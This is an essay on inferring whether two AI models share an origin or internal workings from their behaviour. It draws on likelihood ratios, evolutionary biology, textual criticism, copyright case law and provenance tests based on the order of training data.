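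Errors can distinguish procedures that give the same right answers. Suppose the calculator that uses logarithms keeps only three decimal places. For 7 × 8, it adds 0.845 and 0.903, converts the sum back to 55.98, and rounds to 56. Anyone who tested it and an ordinary calculator only on small numbers would think them equivalent. But for 700 × 800 it gives about 559,758 instead of 560,000. A faulty ordinary calculator would be more likely to drop a digit or fail to carry one.

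Interference is a further clue, because two tasks that use the same machinery should disrupt each other. Anderson reported that memories of faces and of verbal descriptions interfere with each other and follow similar rules, which suggests a common format. Other psychologists had found more interference between two things people saw than between one they saw and one they heard. Anderson thought this might only reflect similar content, because two things people see may share a colour or a shape. The evidence from interference therefore depends on judging which contents are alike.

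Pylyshyn's preferred test was to change what a person believes. Mixed red and yellow light looks orange whatever the viewer believes about colour, so he attributed this to fixed machinery. A person's plan to attend a conference changes as soon as they believe it has been cancelled, so an explanation of the plan has to mention beliefs.

All these methods collect more behaviour, and Anderson's proof allows for a mimic that reproduces the new behaviour too. But someone would have to adjust the mimic's processes to fit each new result, while a model with the right procedure would predict the results without adjustment. Each successful prediction makes that model more credible without proving it correct.

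### Two networks that draw the same skull

Anderson accepted that directly observing a working brain could settle the question, but thought nobody was close to achieving it. In an artificial network, researchers can record every intermediate value. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this for two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull.

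Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Two matching pictures therefore come much closer to establishing behavioural equivalence than any test of two chatbots could.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the parents' networks to make the next generation, and it could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Users had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting.

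Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The second network's picture was effectively identical to the first's.

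To see how each network built up its picture, they made an image of each neuron's activation at every pixel, with red for low and blue for high. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and distinct neurons corresponded to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The network had only 24 different patterns. The trained network had many more, including fine-grained ones that looked nothing like a skull, and its patterns were not symmetric until the final output.

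The researchers then varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter, and another made the skull wink. Most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, the changes distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. As in the earlier example of an engineer who adds a light to a counter, changing the two systems revealed a difference that their outputs did not show.

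Kumar and colleagues chose which of these experiments to illustrate, and tried to show both networks at their best, but they also published the full set. The trained network still looked disordered when they combined its neurons' activations in a different way, and random changes to many weights at once still damaged its picture more than the evolved network's. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and similar disorder in trained networks made only of ReLU neurons.

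The trained network is a distilled model, since it learned only from the evolved network's outputs. An observer who saw the matching skulls would have been right to infer that one network derived from the other, but wrong to infer that the two worked in the same way. Similar behaviour can therefore indicate a shared history without being good evidence of similar internal workings.

The experiment involves tiny networks that each draw one picture, and Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy. They chose the skull network as a model example of order, so it doesn't show how orderly evolved networks usually are. Picbreeder also differed from ordinary training in several ways, including its human judges, its lack of a fixed goal and its growing networks, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the order. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always leads to disorder.

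They offer some evidence that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for stationery and for animals. It might instead have used a single unreliable procedure that changes in wording could disrupt, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the outputs alone.

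### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues examined the inner workings of small networks that had learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. One procedure, which they called the Clock, places the numbers around a dial and turns from the position of 9 through the angle for 5, ending at 2.

The procedure called the Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between 9 and 5. From the centre of the dial, that midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. The sum 1 + 1 also gives 2, but its midpoint is at 1, directly opposite 7. The network therefore has to give the same answer for opposite directions.

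This method fails for 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use the Pizza compensate by combining several dials, each with the numbers spaced differently. Even so, the distance between the two numbers affects how strongly these networks favour the right answer, which it doesn't in networks that use the Clock.

An observer could not distinguish the two procedures from the final answers alone, but could use the probability of each answer to check whether that probability varied with the distance between the numbers. The networks agree on every sum but are not behaviourally equivalent, because their probabilities differ. Many commercial chatbots show users only words, so users cannot see this kind of evidence.

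Zhong and colleagues found that changing the network's attention mechanism could shift it from one procedure to the other. But Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks of both designs learn equivalent representations. If they are right, the example is weaker than it first appeared. It also shows that researchers can disagree about whether two procedures are the same even when they can inspect every weight.

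### Swampman

Davidson told his story in 1987 to separate what something is like now from how it came about. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

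If the events in the Swampman story are possible at all, a duplicate could have a different past from the original. A brain scan would not reveal the difference, because Swampman's brain matches Davidson's exactly. The same holds for AI models. A random number generator could in principle produce every weight of a published model, and different training data could in principle lead to identical weights.

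Davidson thought that the past is part of what makes something a mental state. He held that Swampman, an imagined physical duplicate of him, cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he never learned the word. On this view, someone could know everything about Swampman's present body and still not know whether he has thoughts.

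Block, by contrast, wrote that his lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. He and Davidson could both be right, since the meaning of a word may depend on the past even if intelligence does not.

Philosophers still disagree about Swampman, but resolving the disagreement would not help an investigator find out where a model came from. If Davidson is right, two identical systems with different pasts may not mean the same things by their words. But the investigator would already have to know their pasts to apply his view.

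### How the past disappears, and how traces survive

Swampman depends on an enormous coincidence, but ordinary processes also hide the past whenever many starting points lead to the same result. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its final position does not reveal where it started. Training can have the same effect. Networks that start with different weights and are trained on different arithmetic textbooks will all answer "56" to seven times eight if their training succeeds, so that answer cannot be used to tell their histories apart.

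Information about the past can also fade gradually. Suppose that a switch starts either up or down and has a 10% chance of flipping each minute. After one minute, a switch that started up is nine times as likely to be up as one that started down. This likelihood ratio falls to about 1.24 after ten minutes and about 1.002 after thirty, so by then the switch's position is almost no evidence of where it started.

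The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that events usually leave many traces, and that a few of them are often enough to establish what happened. Carol Cleland used this idea in the early 2000s to defend sciences that study the past. For example, the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago left a layer rich in the metal iridium, along with distinctively damaged grains of quartz, in rocks around the world. Anyone who wanted to hide the impact would have to remove traces from many places.

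Many weak traces can together provide strong evidence, as the switches show. Suppose 1,000 of them started either all up or all down, and each flips independently. If they all started up, about 554 should be up after ten minutes. That result is more than ten billion times as probable if they started up as if they started down, even though each switch alone is very weak evidence. After thirty minutes, however, even 1,000 switches would normally provide almost no evidence of how they started. And if a single motor moved them all together, they would provide no more evidence than one switch.

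Derek Turner, another philosopher of science, objected that nature destroys many traces, and gave dinosaur colours as an example of something scientists might never learn. In 2010, researchers worked out some of those colours from microscopic pigment structures in fossil feathers. Turner is still right that many traces vanish, but the example shows how hard it is to be sure that none remain.

Lewis and Cleland also considered traces anywhere in the world, while someone comparing two chatbots may have only their replies. Training a large model leaves files, bills and employees' memories, but a user cannot inspect them. Replies can still carry many traces, because an investigator can ask about thousands of unrelated things. Rewording one question a thousand times would provide much less independent evidence.

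### Possibility and probability

A single counterexample refutes the claim that identical outputs guarantee the same inside or the same past. Block's machine is a counterexample for the inside if one accepts his verdict on it. The calculators are also counterexamples, and they require no verdict about intelligence. But a counterexample does not show how often such cases occur. People who run into a friend in the street do not wonder whether lightning made a copy of the friend overnight, although they could not rule it out by looking.

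Suppose two chatbots both say that seven times eight is 56, and both also write the same 300-word story, with the same invented names and the same spelling mistake. In both cases, it is possible that neither system learned from the other or from a common source. This is entirely credible for the multiplication, because any competent system would give that answer, but for the story it would take an extraordinary coincidence. Someone who considers only what is possible has to treat the two matches alike, even though the matching story is far stronger evidence of a connection.

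In the skull experiment, the trained networks differed internally from the evolved ones for all three images that Kumar and colleagues examined closely, so a difference in internals behind matching outputs is more than a bare possibility. Three small images are too few to estimate how often large language models differ internally when their outputs agree. The experiment also does not support scepticism about the past, since the images matched in each case because one network had learned from the other.

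## The view that some similarities are strong evidence of a common origin

Statisticians and philosophers of biology have developed ways to calculate how strongly a similarity supports a common origin. On their view, it does so strongly if it would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence, and hardly at all if most systems would show it anyway. A matching 300-word story is therefore better evidence of a connection between two chatbots than a matching answer to seven times eight.

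### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the basic rule in 1965. According to his law of likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis.

Suppose two chatbots both compare time to a river, as about 80% of the replies collected by Schaeffer and colleagues did. If the chatbots are unrelated and each makes the comparison 80% of the time, the probability that both do so is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the second always copies the first, the probability is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.64 = 1.25, so the match barely favours copying. If both instead compare time to a badly folded map, which only one reply in 1,000 normally does, the probabilities are 0.001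 with copying and 0.000001 without it, giving a ratio of 1,000 in favour of copying.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the prior odds of copying by 1,000, so the new odds also depend on how probable copying was beforehand. If copying had a 1% probability at first, or odds of 1 to 99, the folded map raises the odds to 1,000 to 99. Copying is then about 10 times as probable as coincidence, with a probability of about 91%.

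Likelihoodists, such as Anthony Edwards and Richard Royall, report only the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they want to rely on completely objective likelihoods, and prior odds are often a matter of opinion. Hacking came to doubt that a given ratio represents the same amount of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to solve this problem by recalibrating the ratio. Stating the prior odds at least gives the ratio a definite use, since a ratio of ten multiplies any prior odds by ten.

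### Reichenbach's common causes

According to Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in 1956, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Once we know whether that cause occurred, learning about one event no longer changes the probability of the other.

Reichenbach gives the example of a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assumes that the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and that each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.89% of nights. Instead, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, because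 tainted food tends to make both of them ill.

If both actors are ill tonight, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, but they may still have fallen ill separately. The principle supports inferring a common cause from a pattern over many nights, but it cannot guarantee one for a single coincidence.

The pattern need not involve things that look alike. Many English words that begin with "f" have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", such as "fish" and "pez" or "father" and "padre", because both languages descend from Proto-Indo-European. Latin "du" also corresponds systematically to Armenian "erk", although they sound quite different. Similarly, a model trained on translations of another model's replies might share none of its phrases but still make the corresponding mistakes.

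Two things can be correlated without having a common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with higher seas tend to have more expensive bread. Any two things that rise steadily will appear to be linked, because successive years are not independent samples. Two companies' chatbots could likewise improve at mathematics every year without either learning from the other.

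### Darwin's useless traits

Charles Darwin argued in 1859 that the many traits all organisms share are evidence that they descend from a few ancestors, or even from one. But he considered adaptive traits "almost valueless" for tracing descent. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies and fin-like limbs because these help an animal swim, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they are related.

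According to Sober's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (National Humanities Center, 2010), a biologist needs to know whether natural selection favoured a shared trait in both lineages to judge how strongly the trait supports common ancestry. The evidence can be strong even if selection did not shape the trait. The ideal world for tracing descent would have many useless and harmful similarities and few or no useful ones.

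On this view, a correct answer shared by two chatbots is weak evidence of a common origin because every developer trains for correct answers, much as unrelated animals can each evolve a streamlined body. A shared pet phrase that nobody asked for is stronger evidence, like a shared useless organ, and so is a shared persistent mistake, which is like a harmful one.

Darwin's rule that useful similarities are weak evidence of common ancestry has exceptions. He saw such evidence in the bones of a human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin, which share the same arrangement even though they are useful to all three animals. Biologists also regard the nearly universal genetic code as strong evidence of common ancestry, even though it serves the same purpose in all living things.

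### When a shared trait favours common ancestry

Sober and Steel (2018), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, set out five assumptions under which a shared trait always favours common ancestry over separate ancestry. For a trait that a species either has or lacks, they are:

1. The probability that a species has the trait is the same whether or not it shares an ancestor with the other species.
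2. Once the ancestors' traits are fixed, the two lineages change independently, and each species depends only on its own ancestor.
3. Every probability in the calculation lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. If the ancestors were separate, knowing whether one had the trait gives no information about the other.
5. An ancestor's having the trait makes a difference to whether its descendants have it, and the difference goes in the same direction in both lineages.

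The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let *c* be the probability that an ancestor has the trait. Let *a* be the probability that the first species has it if its ancestor did, and *d* the probability if its ancestor did not. Let *b* and *e* be the same probabilities for the second species. With a common ancestor, the probability that both species have the trait is *cab* + (1 − *c*)*de*. With separate ancestors, it is [*ca* + (1 − *c*)*d*] × [*cb* + (1 − *c*)*e*]. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves:

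*c*(1 − *c*)(*a* − *d*)(*b* − *e*)

The third assumption makes *c*(1 − *c*) positive, and the fifth gives the two brackets the same sign, so the product is positive. The same equation applies to the theatre company, with tainted food in place of the ancestor. The product there is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, which is the difference between 7.3% and 2.89%.

The result shows which way the evidence points, but it would hold even if the difference were only slightly above zero. The strength of the evidence depends on how common the trait is and how long ago the lineages split.

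### How strong the evidence is

Sober and Steel calculate the strength for a simple model of evolution. At random moments, a lineage discards its current state and draws a new one from a fixed set of probabilities, regardless of what it had before. The likelihood ratio for common against separate ancestry is then:

LR = 1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × e<sup>−2*rt*</sup>

Here *p* is the probability that any given species has the trait, *r* is the rate at which a lineage draws new states, *t* is the time since the common ancestor, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The exponent includes a 2 because both lineages have been changing for time *t*. The last term, e<sup>−2*rt*</sup>, is the probability *s* (for survival) that neither lineage has drawn a new state since they split.

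The formula follows from two cases. With probability *s*, both species still have the ancestor's state, which is the trait in question with probability *p*. Otherwise at least one has had its state redrawn, and both have the trait with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. The total probability under common ancestry is therefore *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*<sup>2</sup>. Under separate ancestry it is *p*<sup>2</sup>, and dividing the first by the second gives the formula.

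For two AI models that may share a base model, *s* is the probability that later training left the inherited answer unchanged in both. The same arithmetic applies to distillation if *s* is the probability that the student model learned the teacher's answer and kept it.

Two invented examples, both with *s* = 0.5, show the difference. In the first, both models give a correct answer that 90% of models give, so *p* = 0.9 and the ratio is 1 + (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.5, or about 1.06. In the second, both make an odd error that one model in 1,000 makes, so *p* = 0.001 and the ratio is 1 + 999 × 0.5, or about 500. If the investigator started with a 1% probability of a common origin, the correct answer would leave it at about 1%, while the odd error would raise it to about 83%. The contrast doesn't depend on these exact values. Even if both models had certainly kept the inherited answer, the ratio for the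 correct answer could not exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

Heavy retraining weakens the evidence. If *s* were 0.05, the unusual error would have a likelihood ratio of about 51 and would raise the probability of a common origin from 1% to only 34%.

A shared error also has to be rare among unrelated models to be strong evidence of a common origin. On the questions about Colombian law described earlier, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If unrelated models agree that often, a shared mistake can multiply the odds of a common origin by no more than 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15. This is why Zhang and colleagues looked for questions on which an unrelated model rarely repeated the original's mistake.

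Sober's *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* points out that if matches favour common ancestry, mismatches must favour separate ancestry. In the model above, a trait that one species has and the other lacks gives a likelihood ratio of 1 − *s*. With *s* = 0.5, each mismatch halves the odds of a common origin, and nine independent mismatches would cancel the evidence from the shared odd error. Someone who searches thousands of replies and publishes only the striking matches therefore leaves out evidence that could reverse the conclusion.

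### When a useful trait is better evidence than a useless one

Darwin's rule has exceptions, which depend on how natural selection acts. Sober and Steel find that the rule holds when selection pushes lineages towards a trait they did not start with, as it pushed whales towards a fish-like shape. In that case, harmful similarities are the best evidence of common ancestry, followed by useless ones and then useful ones.

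But selection can also preserve a trait that a lineage already has. An organism whose genetic code changed would misread many of its genes, so selection preserves whichever code the lineage inherited. This raises *s* without making any particular code more likely to arise. If useless traits change twice as fast as preserved ones, and each trait has 100 equally probable forms, a preserved trait's likelihood ratio can be up to 5.5 times that of a useless trait.

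Like the genetic code shared by living things, a token vocabulary shared by two language models is evidence of a common origin. Many vocabularies would work, but a developer who changes an existing model's vocabulary has to retrain the model, so derived models usually keep the one they inherited. A shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than a shared genetic code, because developers also use published vocabularies for models they train from scratch.

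### Where the inference fails

Sober and Steel give an example about species in which a similarity favours separate ancestry. It works equally well with chatbots. Suppose that a base model's tone has a 0.49 probability of being chatty, 0.02 of being neutral and 0.49 of being stiff. Developer A retrains only chatty models, Developer B retrains only stiff ones, and both retrain them to be neutral. Both end up with a neutral chatbot.

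If they had started from the same base model, it must already have been neutral, because B would have left a chatty base chatty and A would have left a stiff base stiff. The probability of that is 0.02. If they started from separate base models, A's was chatty or neutral, with probability 0.51, and B's was stiff or neutral, also with probability 0.51. The probability of both is about 0.26, so the match favours separate origins by a factor of 13. This happens because the fifth assumption fails. A chatty base makes a neutral result more likely for A than a stiff base does, but less likely for B.

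A more common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. When traits are independent, an investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios, so two odd errors with ratios of 500 would together have a ratio of 250,000. But suppose that two chatbots both date a novel to 1987 instead of 1978, and both then give the author's age at publication as nine years too high. The second error follows from the first, so it adds no evidence of a common origin. If the probability of a common origin was 1% beforehand, multiplying the two ratios would raise it to over 99.9%, while counting the error once would raise it to only 83%. Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, notes that biologists routinely treat genetic traits as independent even though they certainly are not.

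For AI models, the most serious problem is the fourth assumption, that separate ancestors give no information about each other. Two models with separate origins often share training text, so if a popular website gets a date wrong, both may learn the error.

### Shared training text as a third hypothesis

The odd error has to be assessed very differently once shared text is a third possibility. For a common origin, *p* is still 0.001 and *s* is still 0.5. If the models were built separately from overlapping text, we assume a probability of 0.2 that both took their answer to this question from the same passage. That passage replaces the ancestor in the formula, which gives 1 + 999 × 0.2, or about 201. We also assume that the investigator initially thought shared text about as likely as not. These figures are again illustrative.

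| Hypothesis | Probability before the match | Likelihood relative to independent origins | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | 1% | 500 | 5% |
| Separate origins, shared text | 50% | 201 | 95% |
| Separate and independent origins | 49% | 1 | 0.5% |

The probability of a common origin falls from 83% to about 5%. The shared error still almost rules out coincidence, but it is only 2.5 times as likely under a common origin as under shared text, which is far too little to overcome the higher starting probability of shared text.

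The investigator could do better by checking whether the error occurs in public text. If it doesn't, the probability that both models learned it from the same passage might be 0.001 instead of 0.2. The likelihood for shared text would then drop from 201 to 2, and the probability of a common origin would rise to about 77%.

Another way is to count how many errors the models share. Suppose the first model makes 40 unusual errors and the second repeats 20 of them. We would expect 20 matches from a common origin if *s* is 0.5, but only about eight from shared text. If the errors are independent, the 20 matches and 20 mismatches together favour a common origin by a factor of about 7,000, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 99%. This calculation needs a reliable figure for how often models with overlapping training text share such errors, which could come from control models. It also fails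 if all 20 shared errors came from a single web page, because they would not be independent.

Deborah Mayo raised a related objection to the law of likelihood in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (Error Statistics, 2014). Royall held that observations can only be evidence for one hypothesis over another, never for or against a single hypothesis. Mayo asked which alternative to choose, and what use it is to learn that one hypothesis is less likely than another on the data. Her objection is a good one here because the comparison left out the most plausible rival. The original ratio of 500 was correct, but taking it as support for a common origin in general would have been a serious mistake.

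### Objections to Sober's calculation

Helgeson accepts the principle of comparing probabilities under two hypotheses, but argues that Sober's way of calculating them rarely works in practice. In Sober's model, an exact match on a single trait favours common ancestry whatever the rates of change. But most real comparisons involve near matches, and whether those favour common ancestry depends on details the investigator may not know.

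One such detail is the range of possible traits. Helgeson imagines a bone that is 1 cm long in one species and 4 cm long in another. If the bone could be anywhere from 1 to 10 cm long, the difference is almost no evidence either way. If the maximum is 15 cm, the same difference favours common ancestry, because separate ancestors would probably have been further apart. If the maximum is 5 cm, the difference favours separate ancestry. Helgeson thinks any choice of range is arbitrary, since existing species do not include every possible anatomy.

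This is a serious difficulty for species, because nobody can observe a large sample of life with separate origins. An investigator of chatbots can instead compare replies from many models by different developers to measure how much answers usually differ, without guessing the range of possible answers. Those models may have been trained on the same text, which makes them better controls for ruling out shared text as the explanation for a similarity.

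Helgeson's other objection is that what a small difference shows depends on how quickly species change. If they change very slowly, two descendants of one ancestor should still be almost identical, so even a small difference counts against common ancestry. If they change quickly, the same difference can count in favour of it. Nineteenth-century estimates of the age of geological eras varied by more than a factor of 100, so Darwin's readers could not have known which case applied. The same problem arises when two chatbots nearly match and their developers do not disclose how much they retrained them. Experiments on models with known histories could supply typical values of *s*, but a developer who wants to hide a model's origin may retrain it more than usual.

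Helgeson argues that Darwin mostly relied on a safer inference, from greater similarity to more recent common ancestry. To find out which two of three species are most closely related, a biologist compares family trees that all assume a common ancestor. Stretching every branch by the same proportion does not change which tree fits best, although stretching only some branches can. An investigator can similarly ask whether a suspect model resembles one possible parent more than another. But this comparison will produce a closest match even if none of the candidates is the model's parent, so it cannot settle whether there was a common origin.

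In Sober's first assumption, an ancestor is equally likely to have the trait under both hypotheses, and the rates of change are also the same. The statistician Christian Robert (2010) objected to this in his review of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, arguing that rival models should not share parameters because the parameters of a false model do not correspond to anything real. The assumption is convenient but could mislead. For example, a developer who copies someone else's model may remove its best-known mistakes, which makes those mistakes less probable under copying than the formula assumes. Estimating the probabilities separately, from known relatives and from unrelated controls, avoids the assumption.

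### Errors in manuscripts

Scholars who edit ancient and medieval texts face a similar problem. Scribes copied these texts by hand, most of the copies are lost, and editors have to work out which surviving manuscripts descend from which. Agreement on the correct wording is little help, because every careful copy preserves it. Editors therefore look for shared errors, a method usually associated with the nineteenth-century philologist Karl Lachmann.

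Textual critics give some shared errors more weight than others. Two scribes could easily misspell the same difficult name independently, or skip a line because two lines end with the same word. But if two manuscripts lack the same half-sentence in the middle of a page for no obvious reason, they probably descend from a copy that lacked it. In the formula, the missing half-sentence has a much lower *p*.

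Errors can also help show which text was copied from which. If one manuscript has lost a passage that no later scribe could have reconstructed, and another manuscript still has it, the second cannot descend from the first alone. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI models, because a developer can remove almost any mistake a derived model inherits from the original by training it on correct answers.

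The method works best when each scribe copied from one manuscript. Some scribes combined readings from several, and editors call the resulting text contaminated. The family tree then becomes a network, and two manuscripts can share an error even if their main sources and scribes were otherwise unconnected. A model trained on web text that includes many different chatbots' replies presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

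### Access and similarity in copyright law

Courts have to decide whether one songwriter copied another, usually without a witness. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of taking several of his tunes. Judge Jerome Frank held that Arnstein could prove copying by showing that Porter had access to his songs and that the songs were sufficiently similar. If there was no evidence of access, the similarities had to be "so striking" that they ruled out independent creation. Evidence of access could not prove copying if the songs had no similarities.

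The court thought the similarities alone were too weak to prove copying. But one of Arnstein's songs had sold more than a million copies, so a jury could reasonably infer access, and the court allowed the case to go to trial. Charles Cronin, who comments on music copyright cases, finds that the two men's songs share only a few short motifs.

Evidence of access changes the prior odds. An odd error with a likelihood ratio of 500 raises a prior probability of 1% to 83%. If the accused had almost no opportunity to copy, and the prior was one in 10,000, the same error would raise it to only about 5%.

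In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a copyright claim failed despite close similarity between two songs, where there was little evidence that the defendants had had access to the plaintiff's song. Ronald Selle had played "Let It End" in public two or three times around Chicago and sent it to 11 music companies, eight of which returned it. He later sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". An expert witness found that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of Selle's song matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position, and testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. When Maurice Gibb was played part of Selle's melody, he mistook it for his own. The jury sided with Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeal court upheld the judge's decision.

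The appeal court found hardly any evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard Selle's song, and the Bee Gees had a work tape of themselves composing their own. The court also found that the expert had ruled out independent creation without considering whether both songs drew on an earlier source, such as other popular songs or the Bee Gees' own earlier work. Nor had he compared the two songs with other music of the period, although a tape in evidence showed at least superficial similarities to several other pieces, including one by Lennon and McCartney. The court held that Selle had to show that a common source was unlikely. It added that a repeated error or an unexpected departure from the usual pattern would have made a connection more probable.

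Selle's lawyer suggested that the less evidence of access there is, the more similarity a court should require, and the judges thought this seemed appropriate. The arithmetic of prior odds implies the same rule. But the court also said that a plaintiff must always show a reasonable possibility of access. Cronin reports that other courts and writers have criticised this requirement as potentially too restrictive. This criticism has some merit, because a sufficiently improbable match can outweigh very low prior odds unless copying was impossible.

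Access to a public chatbot is usually easy to establish, since anyone can send it questions and many of its replies are on the web, but a common source is much harder to rule out. Someone who alleges that one model was copied from another needs to show that the two share more odd errors than other models trained on similar text do. Selle's expert did not make this comparison for the songs.

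## The view that only planted marks and records can establish a shared history

The calculations in the previous section depend on how often unrelated models would agree anyway. An investigator can estimate this from control models, but the estimate will be wrong if the suspect model was trained on a website that the controls were not. Some researchers conclude that a natural similarity, however striking, always has another possible explanation, and that proof therefore requires either something random that the owner introduced beforehand or a reliable record of what the developer did.

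*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defends this view for a closely related question, whether a model learned from a particular text. To measure how often a test gives false positives, someone would have to train the same model without the text and see how it behaved. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of its training data and could not afford the training.

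Comparing a text with similar texts is a poor substitute for planting marks in it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on data that contains no extracts from the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because its training data includes reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter. Someone comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the books.

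Someone who plants a random mark that nobody has any reason to repeat can set the probability of a coincidental match, which an investigator of natural similarities can only estimate. For example, a news publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page and later rank all nine-digit numbers by the probability a model assigns to them. If the model did not learn from the page, the hidden number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%.

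Although Zhang, Das and colleagues defend planted marks, they also accept one kind of evidence that nobody planted: a model reproducing a long, unpredictable passage word for word from a short prompt. They think the chance of this happening by accident is negligible. The same reasoning makes a matching 300-word story strong evidence.

### Training order as a random mark

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's training examples as a mark. Developers usually shuffle these examples, and language models remember recent ones slightly better than earlier ones. A model fine-tuned from the owner's weights should therefore remember examples from late in the owner's order slightly better, while a separately trained model should not.

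An owner who can send prompts to the suspect model proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the training data and look up when each one appeared in training.
2. Find the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage.
3. Divide it by the probability that an unrelated reference model gives, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. Rank the passages by this ratio, rank them again by their position in training, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
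5. Calculate how often a random order would give a correlation at least as high. This is the p-value.

Suppose there are only five passages, and the suspect ranks them in exactly the order the owner's model saw them. Five passages can appear in 120 orders. If the suspect has no connection to the training run, each order was equally likely, so the probability of a perfect match is 1/120, or about 0.8%.

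This reasoning needs no control models. A separately trained model may have learned from all the same web pages, but it could not have learned the order in which the owner's software happened to present them. Shared training text, the most troublesome rival explanation in the previous section, can therefore produce a correlation only by chance. By contrast, two Pythia models trained separately on similar text agree so often that, according to Kuditipudi and colleagues, the output test by Nikolić and colleagues would classify them as related.

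The test requires the training data to be in random order. If the owner had trained on difficult text first and simple text later, an unrelated model would also assign higher probability to the later passages, and the test could show a correlation even though the models had no connection. Developers who train in several phases can apply the test within any phase whose data they shuffled.

Unlike a control model, the reference model is used to make the test more sensitive. The p-value stays valid even if the reference is a poor one, as long as it is unrelated to the training order. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia model against its own training order with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and about 10<sup>−19</sup> with a closely matched one.

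The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of about 0.26 across 1,000 passages and about 10<sup>−10</sup> across 100,000.

Sometimes the owner has only a collection of text, such as the posts of a social media account, and cannot prompt the model that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two tests for this. One counts how many short phrases in the text also occur in each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. The other retrains the owner's model several times from a copy saved late in training, with the remaining data in a new order each time. If the text came from the owner's model, it should be more probable under the original than under these retrained copies. The p-values from this second test are approximate, because exact ones would require retraining a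 great many copies.

The researchers used Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training data and its order are public.

| What the owner can obtain | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the suspect model | 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia, 1 to 5 million for OLMo | p-value of about 10<sup>−8</sup> or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
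| Only words from the suspect model, in reply to chosen prompts | 3 million prompts, with one token sampled for each | p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model tested against its own order |
| Existing text, compared by matching phrases | 1.28 million tokens | Median p-value of 0.025 for an unmodified Pythia model |
| The same | 19.2 million tokens | Median p-value of 0.0003 |
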